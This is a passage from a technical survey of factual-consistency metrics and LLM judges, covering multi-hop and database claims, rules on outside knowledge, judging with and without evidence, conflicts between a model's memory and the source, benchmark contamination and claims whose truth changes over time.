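| SummaC, learned | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

AlignScore and MiniCheck gained the most. SummaC hardly changed, as expected, since it compares single sentences even when given a longer passage. On the scientific texts, AlignScore rose from 0.15 to 0.27, but MiniCheck fell from 0.17 to 0.15.

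Without human labels, a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. Experts wrote the summaries of the fictional texts, so most sentences should have support. But MiniCheck gave them an average score of only 0.11 when the evidence included no neighbouring sentences and 0.19 when it included two on each side. Scores that low more likely reflect missing evidence than expert errors. On the legal summaries, MiniCheck averaged 0.84 when given the whole document.

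Mujahid and colleagues also looked at claims whose content is spread through the source. They measured the spread by a claim's average similarity to every sentence in the source, reasoning that a general statement resembles many sentences a little but has no single sentence to support it. On the legal and fictional texts, claims with higher average similarity got lower scores. AlignScore and BARTScore fell most steeply, while MiniCheck and UniEval were steadier. On the scientific texts, scores often rose instead, possibly because several papers repeated the same point.

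They take the lower scores as a sign that the metrics become less reliable. That is plausible for metrics that compare a claim with a few short passages, but without labels, the scores could also be lower because the general claims contain more mistakes. High average similarity can also mean that a document repeats itself, as the scientific texts do, which would make a claim easier to verify.

### Tables and databases

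Evidence may also be split between text and tables. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extended FEVER's approach to both, with 87,026 claims checked against Wikipedia. One claim names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the author of the original story and that author's pen names. The film's information box names both people, and a sentence on the author's page gives the pen names. On average, a claim needs 1.4 sentences and 3.3 table cells, compared with 1.2 sentences in FEVER.

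The baseline system by Aly and colleagues gave the right verdict with complete evidence for only 18% of claims. As with HoVer, much of the difficulty was in the search, which found all the evidence for just 28%. A metric that receives the right cells would avoid that problem, but it would still have to interpret the table, because a cell containing "41" means little without its row and column headings.

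*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) went further and used evidence that no current model could read in full. Each claim concerns a database, and the databases average 11 tables and 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens as text. One claim lists the five California cities with the lowest school enrolment. To check it, a model has to write a database query that adds up or ranks the records, then interpret the result.

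Theologitis and colleagues had GPT-5 write the claims from verified questions and answers, and a panel of other models discard doubtful ones. They then gave 30 models up to 20 database queries per claim. On a balanced test set of about 1,000 claims, where guessing would score 33%, the best results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Supported claims identified | Refuted claims identified | NotEnoughInfo claims identified |
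|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |

Seventeen of the 30 models scored below 55%. GPT-5 mini scored only 36.7% without access to the database, so it could not have answered from memory. Its queries ran successfully 93% of the time, and failed queries were as common when its verdict was right as when it was wrong. Most of its errors therefore came from choosing the wrong query or misreading the result rather than from faulty syntax.

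The best models tended not to answer NotEnoughInfo, while some open models used it far too often. Qwen3, for example, chose it for about half of the claims that the database supported or refuted. In a yes-or-no test that merges NotEnoughInfo with Refuted, GPT-5 mini would have a balanced accuracy of about 85%, and its main weakness would be rejecting a quarter of the supported claims.

### How much of the gap remains

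Large models probably have little room to improve on HoVer when texts are short and the evidence is supplied. In 2025, o1 had a macro F1 of 85.3, while people in the original study reached 90% accuracy on uncleaned labels. These figures use different measures and examples, but they leave room for only a few points of improvement before disputed labels become the main limit. Small checkers have more room to improve, although suitable training data brought ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model, within about four points of o1.

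Much of the newer research on multi-hop claims doesn't use the strongest models. *ReflectFact* (2026) checks HoVer claims with AI agents that run on GPT-4o mini, and *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) uses DeepSeek-Coder. Results from such systems can show whether a method helps, but they are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do with a simple prompt.

More of the gap probably remains for tables and databases. The three best models on ClaimDB were all smaller, cheaper versions, and larger models would very likely do better, since the task is mostly writing queries. More multi-hop training would not be enough for the trained checkers described earlier, because they cannot run queries and the evidence for a single ClaimDB claim is far too long for them to read.

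## Claims that need knowledge the source does not contain

Sometimes the grounding text lacks a fact needed to verify a claim. Readers often supply it without noticing, as when they read that Nick Berg went to Iraq and conclude that he went to the Middle East. Benchmarks differ on whether a metric may use such outside knowledge, and many have no stated rule.

### The Shakira rule

FEVER's annotators were not allowed to use their own knowledge, so Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NotEnoughInfo when the evidence only calls her Colombian. Refuted would require more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship.

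Annotators were to ask whether the sentences they had selected, on their own, gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. If they were unsure, they had to work out what further information would settle it. They were supposed to add any missing information as another sentence of evidence.

The rule can't exclude all outside knowledge. Thorne and colleagues themselves say that "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, but a reader has to know that Hawaii is not part of Fiji to see why. Another FEVER claim, that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, is refuted by evidence that places him in a street gang with roots in South Central Los Angeles. Here the reader has to know that Los Angeles is outside Cuba. Schuster and colleagues, who reprint this example, accept the use of geographical knowledge as long as the reasoning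 is about the evidence. In practice, FEVER seems to allow undisputed background facts but not merely probable inferences, like the one from "Colombian" to "not Canadian".

Names cause a similar problem. An annotator could easily accept "David Beckham was with United" on the evidence that he played for Manchester United, because the annotator knew which page the claim came from. A metric that receives only the claim and the evidence sentence lacks the page context that identifies "United" as the football club rather than, for example, the airline.

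### Strict and permissive standards

*TRUE* takes the strict position that only the grounding text counts as evidence, as in NLI. The best argument for this is that a metric is supposed to detect what a model has added from memory, and someone who has only the source cannot tell a correct addition from an invented one.

The best argument for a permissive standard is that no text spells out everything a reader needs. A metric that rejects "water" because the source uses "H₂O" produces useless warnings. FaithBench, a benchmark of errors in summaries, therefore has a "benign" label for additions that world knowledge or common sense supports and readers find acceptable.

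A strict metric can flag answers that a human reader considers clean. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied the faithfulness metric from RAGAS, a toolkit for testing answers based on retrieved documents, to 20 answers that the author had labelled by hand. The metric flagged unsupported content in all 20, including the five that the author considered clean. It counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the source and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Its results matched the author's labels on 15 answers, but only because it flagged every answer and 15 did contain additions.

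How often does the choice of standard matter? Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and put the disputed cases into a category of their own. A sentence *s* is "out-dependent" if the document *D* does not entail it, but *D* together with external knowledge *E* does:

$$D \nvDash s \quad\text{and}\quad D \cup E \vDash s$$

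In one example, the article says that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket, but the article doesn't explain this.

About 9% of the sentences depended on outside knowledge, and another 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document. The share of inconsistent sentences is therefore 15% if outside knowledge is allowed and 24% if it is not. The difference is larger for some models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were clearly unfaithful, but up to 16% more depended on outside knowledge or had several readings.

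LLM judges follow whichever standard their prompt contains. The prompts in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of summaries, *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing answers from company documents, *DR³-Eval* (2026), a test of research agents, and *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own text, set very different ones:

| Prompt | Treatment of outside knowledge |
|---|---|
| *Averaging Bias* | The source must directly support or trivially entail every factual claim. When in doubt, reject. |
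| *WinSyn* | Common knowledge and trivially true statements count as supported. |
| *DR³-Eval* | Inferences from the source and extensions of it count as supported. Only obvious errors fail. |
| *Play Favorites* | The model may use its own knowledge unless the task requires grounding, as summarization does. |

The green jacket sentence would fail under the first prompt and pass under the third. Under the second, the verdict depends on whether the judge treats golf traditions as common knowledge. The fourth approach is the most sensible for a developer, since a contract summary and an answer to a general question need different standards. But a benchmark has to use the same standard as the metric it tests, or it will count differences between the two standards as errors.

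### Two opposite errors

A metric that lacks the necessary knowledge can reject a claim that an informed reader would accept. In a set of news summaries, Seo and colleagues found a statement that a reader could recognize as supported only by knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. A language model linked the two names, but an annotator who doesn't follow football might not. Missing knowledge of this kind was the main cause of about a fifth of the ambiguous examples in their audit.

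A metric whose model learned the missing knowledge in training can make the opposite mistake and label a true claim as supported when the source doesn't support it. It can also rely on that knowledge when the source contradicts it.

N-gram metrics show the first error most clearly. They treat "Red Devils" and "United" as unrelated words and store no facts that could connect them. Question-based metrics also tend to reject these claims, because the answering model finds no matching answer in the source. NLI models and trained checkers learn some facts in pretraining, but their training examples teach them to reject a claim when a link is missing from the source. This training works only partly, since MiniCheck often accepted WiCE claims even when the source lacked a sentence needed to support them.

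BARTScore leans the other way, because the words of a famous fact are probable with almost any source.

LLM judges know the most, so they are the most at risk of using their own knowledge to call a sentence faithful when the source doesn't support it. Ding and colleagues gave several judges the definition of "out-dependent" sentences, which need knowledge from outside the source, and the judges still classified most of them as faithful. The judges may not have noticed that they were using their own knowledge. When GPT-5 also received web pages that the annotators had consulted, its "out-dependent" verdicts became more precise, but it didn't find more of these sentences.

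### Judging without the evidence

One way to separate memory from reading is to ask the same judge about the same claim with and without the evidence. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, did this with claims that FEVER labels as Supported. They made two sets of 300 false claims by changing a number or replacing a name with a plausible alternative, and matched each set with 300 true ones. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) voted on each claim:

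| What was changed in the false claims | What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Claim only | 58.1% | 42.7% |
| A number | Claim and evidence | 100% | 0% |
| A name | Claim only | 63.9% | 11.9% |
| A name | Claim and evidence | 100% | 0% |

Without evidence, the panel's balanced accuracy was about 58% for numbers and 76% for names. The models evidently retain names more reliably than dates and quantities. A unanimous vote was also weak evidence that a claim was true. On a subset of the changed numbers, all three judges accepted a false claim about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

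The perfect scores with evidence are partly due to an easy test, in which each false claim differs from its evidence in one detail. Zhou and Lin also used 190 false claims from SciFact, which were not made by editing the evidence. A panel of larger models, two of them with at least 70 billion parameters, accepted 44 of these claims from memory, but only 2 of those 44 when it reread them with the relevant abstract.

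Giving the judges a reference made them worse on one set of false claims, those that contradicted themselves. The small panel accepted 1.3% of these claims without a reference and 13.8% with one. The prompt with a reference asked whether the claim was consistent with it, which probably drew the judges' attention away from contradictions within the claim.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran a similar comparison on LLM-AggreFact with three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracies were 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. In one case from RAGTruth, a system had answered that the cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined from the passages it retrieved. The answer looks suitably cautious, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing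 wrong in three attempts. When given the passages, the same judge identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

Giving the judge additional correct information does not always improve its scoring. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues added a correct reference summary beside the source article, and this removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought, probably because the judge began to treat differences from the reference summary as errors. Using only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall that the full source gave.

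A model's memory helps much more when the claims are about public affairs. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC. It classified 51 correctly from the claim alone and 55 with the annotated evidence, but only 24 with evidence from a simple keyword search. They conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, which is right for a complete fact-checking system. But some of the 39 "errors" with retrieved evidence may be good consistency judgements. If the search found nothing useful, a strict judge should answer that there is not enough evidence, and that answer would count as an error against AVeriTeC's label.

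The value of evidence can be compared across several sets of claims. JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese benchmark presented in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, consists of claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on social media. The measures in the table differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

| Judge and claims | Measure | Claim only | With annotated evidence |
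|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges on LLM-AggreFact | Balanced accuracy | 56.5–58.7% | 77.5–79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on AVeriTeC | Accuracy | 81.0% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on ClimateCheck | Accuracy | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.1 on JSFactCheckBench | Macro F1 | 54.9 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on JSFactCheckBench | Macro F1 | 60.0 | 75.3 |

Many LLM-AggreFact claims concern a particular meeting, interview or document that no model could have information about. Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on AVeriTeC's claims, and a model may have read those verdicts in training. On claims like AVeriTeC's, a strong model working from memory can outperform a weaker one with a search tool. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports an average area under the precision-recall curve of 84.0 over nine datasets for GPT-4.1 without evidence, compared with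 76.5 for the much smaller Phi-4-mini with retrieval.

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that, on datasets related to FEVER, every model it tested beat chance when given only the claim. Adding evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 points on FEVEROUS and by much less on HoVer. HoVer's claims were also the hardest to judge from memory. In *GraphCheck* (2025), a model given only HoVer's claims had macro F1 scores of 49 to 52, no better than guessing. A model may have learned each fact in a multi-hop claim and still fail to connect them without the text.

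### When the evidence contradicts what the model knows

If the evidence agrees with what a judge model learned in training, a correct verdict doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers therefore alter the evidence, as Schuster and colleagues did in their symmetric pairs. In the altered evidence of one pair, Magic Johnson played for the Giants "and no other team", so the correct verdict on "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" is Refuted, even though he did play for the Lakers in reality.

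Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 LLM judges in this way on answers to questions. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. In one example, Gianluigi Buffon became either Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or Joyce John II, a random person. For each reference, the judge saw one candidate that matched it and one that did not. These are some of the accuracies on SciQ, a set of science questions:

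| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The first column comes from the test with random references. A judge that rejected both candidates would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded from memory would score 0%. GPT-4o's 49.8% fits the most common error, rejecting a candidate that matched the reference. Llama's 36.2% means it also accepted the true answer in at least 28% of cases, even though that answer contradicted the reference.

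The judges could follow the instructions. When Lee and colleagues used a wrong reference that the judge believed to be right, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples and writing more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. But results from the two Qwen versions suggest that training a model to reason helps a lot, and GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

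GPT-5.2 was less dependable on a harder task, in which models had to answer from a passage alone, even when it contradicted what they believed. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model consistently believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that boulders from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its belief, the largest gap among the six models.

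The model also made the reverse error. When it was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, but only to 71.8% with an absurd one. It seems to weigh the passage by how believable it is, even when the instructions rule this out. This would be sensible in a general assistant, but a consistency judge that does it gives too little weight to a source with a surprising but correct finding.

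These tests do not show how often a judge would make mistakes in ordinary use. Most sources agree with what models learned in training, and checking a FEVER claim is harder than matching two short answers but easier than answering a question from an absurd text. The risk of error is greatest for fiction, recent news and documents that correct a common belief.

### Have the models already seen FEVER?

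*SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), which presents a language model, distinguishes between exposure to a dataset's annotation guidelines, to the text it is based on and to its labels. FEVER is based on Wikipedia, a standard part of language models' training data, so these models have almost certainly been trained on the text. Some smaller metrics have also been trained on the labels, since FEVER is among the listed training sets for AlignScore and several NLI models.

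Commercial language models have probably been exposed to the FEVER labels, which have been on the web since 2018, but this is hard to prove. The usual check is to search the training data for test examples. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that without access to that data, contamination is extremely difficult to detect from a model's behaviour.

In the evidence-deletion test by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini kept 22% of its original accuracy on FEVER after four rounds of deleting the sentences it cited. It kept only 1% on SciFact and 3% on both Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID, a set of claims about the pandemic. The model may have learned more of FEVER's facts in training than of the other datasets' facts. But the difference could also arise because FEVER's documents repeat facts more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept no more than 4% on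 any of the four datasets.

Training on Wikipedia doesn't guarantee a high score. The small judges in *JuryProbe* accepted 43% of the claims with altered numbers, although their training data presumably included the pages with the correct numbers. Zhou and Lin had just created those false claims, so no model could have memorized the labels.

Facts memorized in training can lower a metric's score on NotEnoughInfo claims that happen to be true, although they usually help with Supported and Refuted claims because FEVER's evidence is mostly true. A model that has memorized the 2003 charts, for instance, may accept the claim about "Beautiful" even though the source text gives no year. A metric that does much worse on NotEnoughInfo claims than on Refuted ones may be relying on memorized facts, but NotEnoughInfo claims are also harder because the source text matches them so closely.

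Exposure to the labels is a bigger problem. The Llama model that Deng and colleagues trained on FEVER in the ordinary way became very accurate on that dataset, but it mostly gave the same verdicts when the evidence was removed. Anyone who reports a FEVER score for a current model should also report its score on the same claims without evidence.

### Claims whose truth changes

Memory and evidence can disagree because facts change over time. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won in July 2019. A system that reads her Wikipedia page should change its verdict once someone updates the page.

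FEVER's evidence dates from June 2017. If a page from that time states that Halep has never won Wimbledon, a consistency metric given that page should still accept the claim today, while a judge that relies on memory would reject it. More of FEVER's claims will change in this way over time. The claim that India borders the world's most populous country was true when FEVER's annotators worked, but became false in 2023, when India's population overtook China's.

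*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* tries to control for time. Answers to 46% of JSFactCheckBench's questions can change, so every label applies at a recorded reference time, normally the date the evidence was collected. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee is labelled Refuted as of February 15, 2026, based on a page explaining that the service is currently free. If Japan introduced a charge next year, the label would still be correct for February 15, 2026.

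The benchmark also limited annotators to pages from 1,397 approved domains, including government bodies, universities, news organizations, listed companies and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. It excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might give away the verdict. NotEnoughInfo therefore has a clearer meaning than in FEVER, namely that none of the approved pages the annotators saw settled the claim. About a third of the test claims have this label.

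Models score low on JSFactCheckBench without evidence partly because they can't determine from memory whether the approved pages settled a claim, even if they can judge whether it is true. The scores therefore understate the models' factual knowledge.

Telling a model the reference time had mixed effects. It changed macro F1 by at most 6.3 points, and the change was statistically significant in at least one setting for three of the six models, but not for GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Without evidence, five of the six models scored slightly lower when given the date, so a date alone doesn't help a model recall what was true then.

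Adding the question and the full answer from which a claim came did more harm, even though the prompt told the models to use this context only to work out what the claim referred to. Given the relevant passage, LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, labelled 54% of claims Supported without the context and 93% with it, apparently because it treated the answer being tested as evidence for its own claims.
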